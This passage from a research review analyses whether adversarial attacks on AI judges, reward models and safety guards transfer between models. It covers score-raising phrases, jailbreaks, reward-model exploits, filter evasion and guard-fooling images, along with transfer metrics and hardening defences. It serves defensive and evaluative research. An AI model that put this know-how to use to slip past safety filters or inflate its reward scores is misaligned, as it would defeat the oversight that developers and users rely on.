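| Raina and colleagues: phrase that raises a summary's score | FlanT5-xl → Llama 2 7B | 3.73 → 4.74 | 3.74 → 4.44 | No | The judge's own score |
| The same phrase | FlanT5-xl → Mistral 7B | 3.73 → 4.74 | 1.92 → 1.83 | No | The judge's own score |
| The same phrase | FlanT5-xl → GPT-3.5 | 3.73 → 4.74 | 3.76 → 3.52 | No | The judge's own score |
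| Raina and colleagues: phrases that win comparisons | FlanT5-xl → Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B | 50% → 51–57% | Mild effect at best | No | The judge's own choice |
| Bukharin and colleagues: bad answers with high scores | Three reward models, each → the others | 79–100% | Weak for Skywork, none between the Nemotron models | No | People, for the direct attacks |
| McKenzie and colleagues: text that gets harmful requests past filters | Qwen3 filters → Gemma 2 filters | – | 33% | No | LLM judge |
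| Shi and colleagues: safe images that look unsafe to a guard | Four image guards, each → the others | 75.6–85.9% | 0.7–3.7% | Different image encoders, according to the paper | The guard's verdict on safe images |
| Noirot Ferrand and colleagues: jailbreaks | Half of Llama 2 → all of Llama 2 | – | 70% | Yes, the same weights | A classifier of refusals |
| Nahin and colleagues: jailbreaks | Chat models → Llama Guard 3 and 4, OpenAI moderation | No judge attacked | Guards failed to flag the prompts | Some from the Llama family | The guard's verdict |

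### Phrases that raise a judge's score

Raina and colleagues searched for their phrases using only FlanT5-xl, then tried them on three larger judges from other developers. They chose each phrase to raise one particular rating. The next table shows the attacked text's average rank among the 16 summaries of an article or the six replies in a conversation. Without an attack, the average rank is 8.5 for summaries and 3.5 for replies. The phrases are four words long unless noted.

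| Rating under attack | FlanT5-xl (surrogate) | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 1.03 | 2.30 | 10.46 | 9.48 |
| Summaries, consistency | 1.71 | 7.82 | 10.07 | 7.63 (one word) |
| Replies, overall quality | 1.07 | 1.09 | 2.98 | 3.79 |
| Replies, continuity | 1.86 | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.86 |

Llama 2 was the easiest target, and the phrase for continuity worked on every judge. Both phrases for summaries made Mistral rank the attacked summary lower.

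The continuity phrase raised Mistral's average rating only from 2.01 to 3.27 out of 5, but the attacked reply still ranked near the top because Mistral gave the other replies low ratings. The introduction to Raina and colleagues' paper, however, states that the phrases cause all three larger judges to return the maximum score regardless of the text.

Adding a word to a phrase can also make it work better on the surrogate but worse on the target. A three-word phrase raised GPT-3.5's average rating of the overall quality of replies from 2.57 to 3.61. Adding a fourth word raised FlanT5-xl's rating from 4.42 to 4.63 but lowered GPT-3.5's to 2.36, below its rating without an attack. An attacker who could test phrases only on FlanT5-xl would therefore have chosen the four-word phrase. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases may start to fit peculiarities of the surrogate.

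The study gives identical numbers for FlanT5-xl and GPT-3.5 on the continuity of replies, so one set is probably a misprint. The numbers look like GPT-3.5's, because every average is a whole number divided by 48, the number of test conversations, and GPT-3.5 gave whole-number ratings, while FlanT5-xl's expected scores could take any value. If they are GPT-3.5's, the effect of this phrase on FlanT5-xl is unknown, and the continuity results can't show whether FlanT5-xl is easier to fool when it scores replies than when it compares them.

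The attack phrases for comparisons hardly worked even on FlanT5-xl, so we can learn little from them about transfer. Raina and colleagues left GPT-3.5 out of the comparison tests because of the cost.

### Reward models and filters

Attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron reward models partly because of how Bukharin and colleagues searched for them. For the attacks on Skywork and on Nemotron 340B, the search required a second reward model, Nemotron 70B, to score the answers very low. The failure of those answers on Nemotron 70B is therefore not evidence about transfer in general.

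Attacks in the other direction, from Nemotron 70B to Nemotron 340B, are a fairer test, and they didn't transfer either. But the second model in that search was one of Nvidia's in-house reward models, so the same problem would arise if it resembled Nemotron 340B. A search that depends on disagreement between two models generally underestimates how many errors reward models share.

McKenzie and colleagues' 33% success rate, by contrast, is probably higher than an attacker could achieve without testing anything on the target. They developed the attack on filters built from Qwen3 and tried it on filters built from Gemma 2, with a more complex prompt. They present the result as initial evidence that attackers need no access to the target, but to save time they picked the best candidates by testing them on the target's individual filters. They argue that an attacker could test candidates on the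 complete pipeline, though that would take more queries. The transferred attack also wouldn't work on filters that check an answer while the model is still writing it.

### Images that fool only one guard

Shi and colleagues studied false alarms, where a guard rejects a harmless request. In their scenario, an attacker posts slightly altered pictures of ordinary things online, and other people use them in requests to an AI service, for example to edit a photo. Since the attacker can't know what people will write, the altered picture has to work with many different texts.

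One study attacked four guard models that read both images and text: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA Guard, Qwen Guard and ShieldVLM. The attack used white-box access and changed each pixel value by at most 16/255. The search moved the guard's internal representation of a safe picture towards its representations of many unsafe pictures, and raised the probability of an "unsafe" verdict on a set of sample requests.

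The test paired each picture with ten new requests, such as questions about its contents. With the original pictures, the guards flagged at most 0.4% of these requests. With the altered pictures, the rate rose to 82.8% for Llama Guard 3 Vision, 79.2% for LLaVA Guard, 85.9% for Qwen Guard and 75.6% for ShieldVLM. The attack could also make a guard report a chosen category of harm. It made Llama Guard 3 Vision label safe pictures as violent crime 80.6% of the time.

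The attacks rarely transferred between guards. Pictures developed on Llama Guard 3 Vision triggered false alarms from LLaVA Guard 0.9% of the time and from Qwen Guard 3.7%. The other ten pairings gave rates between 0.7% and 3.7%. Even the highest rate could come from only four of about 100 pictures, if each worked with all ten requests.

The altered pictures often still worked after moderate damage. In a test on Llama Guard 3 Vision with half the permitted pixel change, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time with undamaged pictures, 71.2% after the researchers compressed them, and 61.4% after they averaged neighbouring pixels. The attack also worked on new requests, but it did not transfer to a different guard model.

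This result is hard to reconcile with the theory of adversarial examples because the experiment closely resembles the ones behind that theory. Both use images, small pixel changes and a gradient-guided search, so the differences between text and images can't explain why the attack failed to transfer. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, an attack designed against one network fooled a combination of twelve almost as often as an attack designed against all of them. Attacks also still transfer strongly between recent image classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks developed on robustly trained networks reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to 26.58%.

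These results are especially hard to explain with the features account. Shi and colleagues aimed for what many unsafe pictures have in common, and their success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision rose from 38% with one unsafe picture to 85% with 100. If the search had found a pattern that really distinguishes unsafe pictures, the other guards should have reacted to it too. The changes behaved more like adversarial bugs, which exploit flaws specific to one set of weights.

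The prediction may still hold, though, because Shi and colleagues weren't trying to make the attack transfer. They describe low transfer as desirable, since a company that attacks a competitor wouldn't want its own guard to react to the same pictures. A search for pictures that work on several guards at once might have produced higher transfer rates.

The attack also had to produce a verdict that these guards almost never give to everyday pictures. *MissClick* (2026) suggests that this makes transfer harder. It tested altered screenshots on two models that locate things on a computer screen. Attacks transferred 14–55% of the time when any wrong click counted as success, but 2–9% of the time when the click had to land on a chosen spot. A guard has only two verdicts, but getting it to call a photo of a parked van "unsafe" may be about as hard as causing a click on a chosen spot.

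Finally, the networks in the older experiments had learned the same task from similar data. Shi and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to the guards' different image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers, but didn't test this. Tramèr and colleagues had already shown with their two-pixel mark that attacks can fail to transfer between vulnerable models that rely on different features. The results on guards are therefore evidence against the general prediction that attacks transfer between separately trained judges, but not against the narrower claim that they transfer when the judges share features.

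### Half of a model as the surrogate

A chat model with safety training decides whether to answer or refuse a request. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute this decision to a safety classifier inside the model, which they tried to extract. They kept only the model's first layers and trained a small classifier on their output to predict whether the whole model would refuse. The best of these classifiers reached an F1 score above 80 with as little as 20% of the model.

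They then attacked the extracted classifier and tried the resulting prompts on the whole model. When the classifier used half of Llama 2, the attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 22% for attacking the whole model directly. Attacking the classifier also took about 350 seconds per prompt instead of 850 and used less than half the memory.

Attacking the extracted classifier works better than attacking the whole model, probably because the two attacks have different aims. Attacks on the whole model commonly try to make it start its answer with a particular sentence of agreement, which is only a rough stand-in for compliance. An attack on the extracted classifier directly targets the decision to refuse. In the study, safe and unsafe prompts were also easier to tell apart in the model's intermediate layers than in the last one, so the later layers may add little that the attack needs.

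The surrogate consists of the target's own weights, so this is transfer within one model, and the 70% figure doesn't measure transfer between two separately trained judges. An attacker also needs white-box access to build the surrogate. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so some of those answers may have been useless to an attacker.

### Prompts that nobody aimed at a guard

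Nahin and colleagues attacked chat models that write several answers to a request and let a scoring model pick one. They changed the prompt until the candidate answers became alike and tended to comply with the request, which left the scoring model fewer safe answers to choose from. They ran this search on surrogate models, including Llama 3.1 8B, using requests from AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. The search did not reward getting past a guard, but they report that Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service failed to flag the resulting prompts.

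Whether an attack has transferred to a second guard depends on how many of the original requests that guard would have let through. Suppose 80 of 100 altered prompts pass. If 10 of the original requests also passed, and still pass when altered, the attack reversed 70 of 90 correct verdicts, or 78%. If 75 of the originals passed, it reversed only 5 of 25, or 20%, and most of the altered prompts passed because the guard was poor.

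The second case is plausible. Llama Guard 3 8B missed nearly four fifths of Young's harmful public prompts without any search, although many of those prompts were jailbreaks and it may well do better on AdvBench's plain requests.

Several judges can also make the same error on an input that nobody optimized to fool them, and this can look like transfer. Zhao and colleagues' near-empty answers fooled many judges, but nobody had optimized them against one judge's weights, so the result doesn't measure how widely an optimized attack would transfer.

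### Making the rates comparable

Raw transfer rates mix two things: how well the attack carries over, and how easy the target is to fool. Normalised transfer separates them by dividing by the success of a direct attack:

normalised transfer = success on the target of an attack developed on a surrogate / success of a direct attack on the same target.

For images developed on Llama Guard 3 Vision and tested on Qwen Guard, this ratio is 3.7 / 85.9, or about 0.04. An attacker with access only to Llama Guard 3 Vision would achieve about 4% of what direct access to Qwen Guard allows. For LLaVA Guard, the ratio is 0.9 / 79.2, or about 0.01.

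McKenzie and colleagues' attack has a normalised transfer of 0.46 (33 / 71), about ten times the figure for Qwen Guard. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the direct and transferred attacks on the pipeline used different methods. The direct attack took 507 hours of computation and relied only on whether the filters let a text through. The transferred attack took 15 hours and used the surrogate filters' exact scores. With equal effort, the ratio could be higher or lower.

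For the attack on half of Llama 2, normalised transfer is 70 / 22, or 3.2. A figure above 1 means the direct attack was far from the best possible, since anyone with access to the whole model could also have attacked half of it. A weak direct attack therefore makes transfer look stronger than it is.

When a target makes many errors without an attack, both rates need a correction. If B is the share that passes unaltered, T the share that passes under the transferred attack and D the share that passes under a direct attack, the corrected figure is

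(T − B) / (D − B).

The invented guard lets through 75% of harmful requests when they are unaltered and 80% under a transferred attack. If a direct attack gets 95% through, the uncorrected ratio is 80 / 95, or 0.84, which looks like nearly perfect transfer. Subtracting the 75% baseline from both rates gives a corrected ratio of 5 / 20, or 0.25. The correction barely changes the conclusion for Shi and colleagues' guards, because they hardly ever raised a false alarm without an attack.

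Researchers have tested few pairs of models, and normalising can't make up for that. McKenzie and colleagues used one surrogate and one target, and Raina and colleagues used one surrogate and three targets. Shi and colleagues' twelve pairings come from four guards, so one unusual guard would affect half of them. Reversing a pair can also change the result. In *MissClick*, 54.72% of one method's attacks transferred from UGround to OS-Atlas, but only 14.16% transferred in the other direction.

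Published transfer rates are probably too high on the whole, because researchers who present a new attack have more reason to report that it transfers than that it doesn't. Shi and colleagues had the opposite incentive, because low transfer suited the scenario they described.

An attacker with many surrogates can often fool a judge even if attacks rarely transfer from any single surrogate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied classifiers that detect manipulated images. With one attack method, an attack developed on a single surrogate fooled another detector 7.21% of the time on average. When an image counted as a success if the version from any surrogate fooled the target, the rate for the median target was 96.94%, because different surrogates produced attacks that worked on different images.

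Even low rates can add up in this way. If 30 surrogates each had an independent 7.21% chance of producing a version that works, at least one would succeed for about 89% of images. The paper calls its combined rates upper bounds because the attacker needs some response from the target to find out which version works. An attacker who used three of Shi and colleagues' four guards as surrogates could fool the fourth in at most about 11% of cases, three times the highest single rate. A larger set of surrogates might raise that figure considerably.

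## What decides whether an attack transfers?

An attack developed on filters built from Qwen3 got past filters built from Gemma 2 a third of the time, while altered pictures almost never fooled a second guard. There are five main explanations for why some attacks transfer and others don't:

- Similar behaviour: the two judges give similar verdicts on nearly all inputs, including very strange ones.
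- Aligned representations: the judges encode a text internally in nearly the same way.
- Shared origins: the judges started from the same base model or learned from the same data.
- Shared robust training: developers trained both judges to resist attacks, and this left both with the same remaining weaknesses.
- Meaning: the attack works through what it says, so any judge that understands the text can react to it.

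The explanations are hard to separate, because two judges built on one base model usually also encode texts alike and behave alike.

### The same function in different coordinates

Two earlier studies found that image jailbreaks do not transfer between vision-language models (language models that also accept images), although text jailbreaks do transfer between language models. To explain the difference, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its representation, the list of numbers the model computes from the input.

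They start with a simplified network. It turns an input x into a representation φ(x) of H numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

The readout is the list of weights, w. A second network has the same representation, rotated to Q⁻¹φ(x), and a readout rotated to match, Qᵀw. The rotations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input.

Both networks compute the same function, so an attack that changes the input has the same effect on both and transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a change δ directly to the representation, the first network's output moves by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These shifts are equal for every δ only if the rotation Q leaves the readout direction w unchanged.

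The most damaging change δ of a given size points along w. The damage to the second network divided by the damage to the first, called the transfer ratio, then equals the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated version. If the rotation turns w by 60 degrees, half of the damage transfers. At 90 degrees none does, and beyond that the attack moves the second network's output in the opposite direction from the one the attacker intended.

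A random rotation sends w to a random point on a sphere in H dimensions. The transfer ratio is that point's height above the equator, with w as the pole, so concentration of measure keeps it small. The average size of the ratio is about

√(2 / (πH)),

or 0.012 for H = 4,096, a common size for language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attack keeps about 1% of its effect, and half of the time this small remainder helps the target instead of harming it. The chance that the attack keeps at least a tenth of its effect, in either direction, is below three in a billion. Gupta and colleagues write that the size of the harm falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, but their own formula falls much more slowly, since four times as many dimensions only halve it. What falls exponentially is the chance of strong transfer.

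The perfect transfer of input attacks follows from the assumption that the two networks agree on every possible input, but real judges don't. Two judges that are each right about 95% of test messages must agree on at least 90% of them, but they may still disagree on a string of gibberish that no test contains. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

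The proof is still useful for text judges because a text attack changes the input. A judge and a rotated copy of it would fail on exactly the same texts, however different their internal representations. So aligned representations can't by themselves make a text attack transfer, and matter only as a sign that two judges probably behave alike.

### Tests on real networks

Gupta and colleagues first trained ten image classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting point. They then searched for a single change that would make a classifier mistake pictures from one class for another chosen class. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the one under attack, or slightly less well. Changes to the representation transferred little or not at all, except sometimes at the first layer, where the classifiers had probably not yet diverged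 much. Attacking up to seven classifiers at once didn't help.

The permitted changes were large, though, from 0.25 to 1.0 per pixel value. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest limit was about four times the 16/255 that Shi and colleagues allowed, and the largest would let an attacker replace the whole image. Some of the transfer between classifiers could then come from visible features of the chosen class.

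For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed into the model in place of encoded words and need not match any real word. Using eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, they developed soft prompts of 80 lists on one model and tried them on others with the same number of dimensions. The prompts overwhelmingly failed on the other models. But they compared this result with an older study rather than running a text attack on the same eight models. In that study, text suffixes developed on Vicuna, an open chat model, had some success against four commercial models. The soft prompts also varied a lot in strength between runs, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation.

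Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The researchers further trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved it at several stages, which gave 13 versions including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on another version as on the one they were made for. The average cosine similarity between two versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

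Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99, nearly the same as the related versions, on a second measure of similarity, CKA, which ignores rotations. These pairs resemble the case in the proof, where two networks arrange their inputs in the same pattern but in different coordinates.

The 13 versions share both a base model and aligned representations, so the test can't show which of the two mattered. Shuffling the internal dimensions of one version and adjusting its weights to compensate could separate them. The shuffled model would have the same origin and give the same answers, but according to the proof, soft prompts should stop working on it. Gupta and colleagues mention random permutations of the weights as a possible defence but did not test them.

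The final tests used 16 vision-language models built from a shared set of parts. Text suffixes developed on two of them had success rates from 0% to 100% on the other 14, even within a single attack. The suffixes seemed to work better on models with the same underlying language model, while sharing an image component made little difference. Earlier attempts to transfer image jailbreaks within the same set had failed, even when they attacked eight models at once.

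Gupta and colleagues conclude that a picture behaves like a change to the representation, because each vision-language model has a separate component that translates pictures into numbers for the language model in its own way. This interpretation would explain why Shi and colleagues' pictures fooled only one guard. In the proof, however, a picture counts as an input, so the failure also means that the models react differently to altered pictures.

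The attacks did transfer when the researchers skipped the image components and searched directly for numbers to feed into the language model. But no two models encoded ordinary pictures similarly at this point in the network, so the researchers' measure of similarity failed to predict the transfer. This may be because it compared how the image components encode pictures, not how the language models respond to the numbers.

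### What a successful suffix does inside a model

Similar behaviour would be a more useful explanation if something measurable predicted it. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for such predictors in four small chat models. They used GCG to generate 100 nonsensical suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 combinations per model. Most of the study therefore concerns universality, meaning whether a suffix works across requests on one model, rather than transfer between models.

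The predictors depend on a model's refusal direction, which is the average internal activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Moving the activations in this direction makes the model more likely to refuse. For each combination, Ball and colleagues measured how far the request alone pointed in the refusal direction, how far the suffix moved the activations in the opposite direction, and how far it moved them in any other direction.

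The push away from refusal was the strongest predictor of success in three of the four models. With all predictors considered together, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 for Llama 3.2 and by about 37 for Llama 2. In Vicuna, the request's own position mattered more. Movement in other directions had a small effect, which was positive in some models and negative in others. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success, so a suffix found for one weapons request is hardly more likely to work on another weapons request than on a fraud request.

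The evidence about transfer between models comes from only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama, which was harder to attack, worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama. The push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but so few attacks succeeded from Qwen to Llama that no predictor was statistically significant.

A strong push is also nearly the same thing as the outcome it predicts, since a model that no longer represents a request as one to refuse will probably answer it. Ball and colleagues therefore tested whether rewarding the push during the search would produce better suffixes. With the best setting, successes on Llama 3.2 rose by about half, from 552 to 855 in 40,000 combinations, but the success rate was still only 2.1%, up from 1.4%. The strongest settings lowered the number of successes.

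For a safety judge, the equivalent would be the direction that separates texts it labels unsafe from those it labels safe. Even if two judges had such directions in completely different coordinates, a phrase would transfer if it pushed each judge along its own direction. This account fits Gupta and colleagues' proof, but it doesn't explain why the same words would push both judges the same way.

### Defended models share their remaining weaknesses

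Robust training could make attacks transfer more easily if it removes the weaknesses unique to each model and leaves the ones all models share. *Defense That Attacks* compares image networks with and without robust training, as both surrogates and targets. The table shows the targets' accuracy on attacked images, so a lower figure means stronger transfer.

| Attack developed on | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
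|---|---|---|
| Robust networks | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Robust networks are less accurate to begin with, so the fair comparison is down each column, between surrogates used against the same type of target. Replacing an ordinary surrogate with a robust one cut accuracy by a further 35 percentage points for robust targets, but only 6 points for ordinary ones. In one example, a picture of an ostrich, the robust network relied on the bird's head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. If robust networks all rely on the same meaningful parts of a picture, an attack that disrupts those parts should work on all of them, but a few example pictures are thin evidence for this.

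Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that attacks allowed to change each pixel by up to 16/255 can damage a picture enough to confuse many models that share no particular weakness. When they limited the change to 4/255, attacks transferred between four robust classifiers only 5.8% of the time on average.

The transfer rate to robust classifiers is still high relative to direct attacks, which succeeded against them only 14–42% of the time. Normalised transfer, the transferred success rate divided by the direct one, averages 0.18. An attack from an ordinary classifier fooled other ordinary ones 2.8% of the time. If direct attacks on those nearly always succeed, as they did on the surrogate, the normalised figure is about 0.03. Most of the sixfold difference comes from the direct rates, since robust training made direct attacks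 much less successful and transferred attacks slightly more successful.

Wang and colleagues' main result, an average transfer rate of 80.4%, is for purifiers, which try to remove an attack from a picture before a classifier sees it. The researchers developed attacks on one purifier and tried them on eight others, where they succeeded 58–96% of the time. All the purifiers protected the same classifier, and the attacks fooled that classifier 87.6% of the time with no purifier at all. The attacks therefore only had to survive a second purifier, without having to fool a second classifier. The shared classifier doesn't fully explain the transfer, because attacks developed on a simple blurring filter did much worse against the strongest purifiers. But the experiment can't show how well the attacks would transfer if the classifiers differed.

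A smaller test in the same study separated the effect of shared origins from that of shared robust training. It used CLIP, a widely used image encoder, and three robust versions of it, each connected to the same language model. Attacks developed on the original CLIP fooled systems with the robust versions at most 0.6% of the time. Attacks transferred between the robust versions 6–12% of the time, and between the two most similar versions the transfer rate was about 90% of a direct attack's success rate. All four encoders have the same design and origin, so a shared origin wasn't enough for attacks to transfer well once further training had changed how the encoders respond.

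The image results offer limited evidence about safety judges. Wang and colleagues exclude detectors of adversarial inputs from their study because they expect these to behave like ordinary two-way classifiers and not to share weaknesses in the same way, but they did not test this. Safety judges detect harmful content rather than adversarial inputs, but most are also ordinary classifiers in this sense. Filters trained on attacked examples, such as Anthropic's, are closer to robust classifiers. If several developers trained their guards on the same published jailbreaks, the guards might come to miss the same new ones, but the image results make this only a reasonable guess.

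### Detectors that differ in known ways

Researchers have varied the possible causes of transfer separately in deepfake detectors, but not in anything closer to a safety judge. Like a guard model, a deepfake detector learns to flag unwanted content that an attacker wants it to miss. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* used 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of training data. For each detector, the researchers altered 2,000 manipulated images to try to fool it, then tested the altered images on all the other detectors.

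The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate. Each figure comes from comparing pairs of detectors that share the property with pairs that don't, while holding the other properties fixed. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks, and CW-EOT looks for changes that still work after the picture has been slightly rotated, shifted or blurred with noise.

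| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Training data | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Broad family of designs | +3.7 | +7.1 |

Every shared property helped both attacks transfer, but the order of importance differed. A shared design mattered most for AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered most for CW-EOT. CW-EOT also transferred better overall, at 19.5% compared with 7.2%. One plausible reason is that CW-EOT's changes must survive small rotations, so they have to disturb a pattern the detector learned from its data, while AutoAttack can use quirks of one design. The researchers suggest something similar but did not measure the detectors' internal representations. They also trained each detector only once, so they couldn't measure how much two training runs of the same detector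 would differ.

Text judges that share a base model share both its design and its pretraining. If the two effects add up, a shared base would increase transfer by roughly 32 to 35 percentage points, more than any single property in the table.

But attacks can transfer between detectors that don't have the same design or the same training data. The researchers excluded every surrogate that had the target's design or all of its training data, then counted the best result from the rest. The attacks still succeeded on 64.5% of images on average. The remaining surrogates could still share the target's pretraining, so this result doesn't show how well attacks transfer between detectors that share only their task.

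### Which explanation fits judges of text?

A shared base model can't account for all the transfer between text judges, because McKenzie and colleagues' attack and some of Raina and colleagues' phrases worked on judges from other developers. The results with CLIP also suggest that an attack may not transfer between guards that share a base if they have had enough further training.

Similar behaviour is a weak explanation as it stands because it is compatible with every result. If the only evidence that two judges react alike to strange text is that an attack transferred between them, the explanation merely restates the result. It would be stronger if similarity on other texts predicted transfer. One possible test is whether pairs of judges with more overlap in their ordinary errors also share more attacks. Hossain and colleagues measured this overlap, which varies between pairs and doesn't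 depend on any attack.

When people write attacks without a surrogate model, the meaning of the text best explains why the attacks transfer. In Li and colleagues' test, a request for a general explanation got many messages past judges from two developers, as we would expect if the judges responded to its meaning. However, the statement that an email was a training example worked on Llama Guard 3, had no effect on Jev, and backfired on Prompt Guard 2. These judges may all have processed the statement but given it different weight. If so, even an easily understood attack transfers only between judges that weigh its content similarly.

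Meaning explains transfer less well for phrases found by search. Raina and colleagues' phrase for attacking judgments of summary quality consists of words of praise, yet it raised the scores Llama 2 gave and lowered the scores Mistral gave. On Jev, rearranging the words of a successful phrase removed nearly all of its effect. Phrases like these probably transfer when two judges have learned similar responses to particular words, which is more likely if they share a base model or training data. The results on deepfake detectors also suggest that no single factor may decide transfer, because the most important factor depended on the attack.

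An experiment could separate the explanations by varying judges one factor at a time, as the deepfake study did. Researchers could train judges from two base models by different developers, on two independently collected sets of safety examples labelled under one policy, with and without attacked examples. Three training runs for each of the eight combinations would produce 24 judges and 552 ordered pairs, far fewer than the 3,540 pairs of deepfake detectors. The researchers would run the same search on every judge, test the results on all the others, and report the corrected normalised transfer, using random text of the same length as a control.

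| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Shared base model | Transfer is higher between judges with the same base, even when their safety examples differ |
| Shared safety data | Transfer is higher between judges with the same examples, even when their bases differ |
| Shared robust training | Transfer is highest when both judges learned from attacked examples |
| Similar behaviour | Overlap in ordinary errors predicts transfer among pairs that share the same factors |
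| Meaning | Attacks still transfer after a paraphrase, whatever the judges share |

A separate test with soft prompts is needed to show whether aligned representations affect transfer, because a text attack has the same effect on a judge and on a copy whose internal representations have been rotated. Training the same judge several times would show how well attacks transfer between judges that differ only by chance. If few attacks transferred even between these judges, chance differences would be enough to explain low transfer between guards from different companies.

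## What makes a judge harder to fool, and at what cost?

Low transfer gives little protection against an attacker who can test texts on the judge itself. To resist that attacker, a judge has to make fewer errors that a search can find. Developers have tried four main approaches: training the judge on known attacks, rejecting improbable text, combining several judges, and using a larger judge or one that reasons before it answers. Many published tests omit an adaptive attack on the finished defence.

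### Training on known attacks

To stop judges from accepting near-empty answers, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of such answers, labelled as wrong, to an existing training set of 160,000 labelled answers. They made these examples by taking 20,000 questions from the set, having GPT-4o-mini solve each one step by step, and keeping only the first sentence of each solution. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples. Multi-sub RM is a useful comparison because it has the same base model as the smaller one and was trained on only the original 160,000 examples.

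| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one set | Accuracy, VerifyBench | Accuracy, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B), ordinary examples only | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Retrained 7B, with the added sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% |
| Retrained 32B, with the added sentences | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% | 86.8% |

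Ordinary task training and a different prompt together had already removed about 90% of the 7B model's errors. The added sentences helped most in the worst case, cutting acceptance from 11.5% to 2.9%. With them, accuracy fell by half a percentage point on one test and rose by about two points on the other.

Zhao and colleagues' test of the retrained judges was not adaptive. They had found new near-empty answers by searching 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary entries for those closest in meaning to the known ones. They report how well these new answers fooled GPT-4o, but not whether they fooled the retrained judges.

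Bukharin and colleagues paired each bad answer that Adv-RM had found with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and marked the ordinary one as better. They needed no human labels because Adv-RM's answers were nearly always worse. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and ran Adv-RM against it again. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer succeeded.

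The hardened reward model scored 84.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.3% for one trained in the ordinary way. A language model trained against it kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps. In the simulated setting, however, the best quality it reached was only slightly higher. The main benefit is therefore more leeway in when to stop training, since a developer who stopped ordinary training at the right moment would get nearly as good a model. The whole process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final language model worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

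This test was partly adaptive because each round searched for errors in the new model. But every round used the same method, so errors that both of Adv-RM's reward models make can go undetected in every round. Zhang and colleagues' search for gibberish needs no second model, so it would be a more independent test. Bukharin and colleagues also hardened only models with eight billion parameters, not the three leading reward models they had attacked.

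For guard models, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, left the existing weights unchanged and inserted a small network just after the layer that turns tokens into lists of numbers. If x is a token's list, the small network calculates a correction Δ(x), and the guard continues with

x + γ × Δ(x).

The factor γ starts at about zero, so the guard initially behaves as before. Training on 600 examples, half of them attacked, then adjusts γ and the correction. Other small additions change how much the guard attends to each token and smooth rapid changes from one token to the next. Together they add less than 0.1% to the model's parameters and about 2% to its response time.

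The table shows Llama Guard 3's accuracy, averaged over 12 attacks with 100 examples each.

| Test set | Attacked texts, original guard | Attacked texts, hardened guard | Unaltered texts, hardened guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3% | 94% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2% | 92% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 22% | 87% | 92% |

The original guard scored 100% on unaltered texts only because Lv and colleagues kept just the texts on which it agreed with OpenAI's moderation service and a human. The hardened guard got 8% of these clear cases wrong, and we don't know how much accuracy it loses on more doubtful texts. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so the 8% it got wrong there are harmful requests that the original guard caught.

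The 600 training examples came from the same three test sets and covered the same broad types of attack: added strings, replaced words and rewritten sentences. Even so, two of the rewriting attacks reduced accuracy on AdvBench to 73% and 66%. Lv and colleagues report no attack designed against the hardened guard. An attacker with its weights could include the correction when calculating gradients, so the 87–94% probably overstates its resistance to such an attacker.

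### Rejecting improbable text

Instead of changing the judge, an operator can check texts before the judge reads them. Raina and colleagues used a Mistral model with seven billion parameters to calculate

−log P(x) / n,

where P(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the text x, and n is the number of tokens. They call this quantity perplexity (the usual definition takes its exponential), and a high value means unusual wording. They tested the check on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked texts, setting the threshold for each attack phrase to give the best F1 score. The scores were between 0.70 and 0.82. That is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every text would give an F1 score of 0.67.

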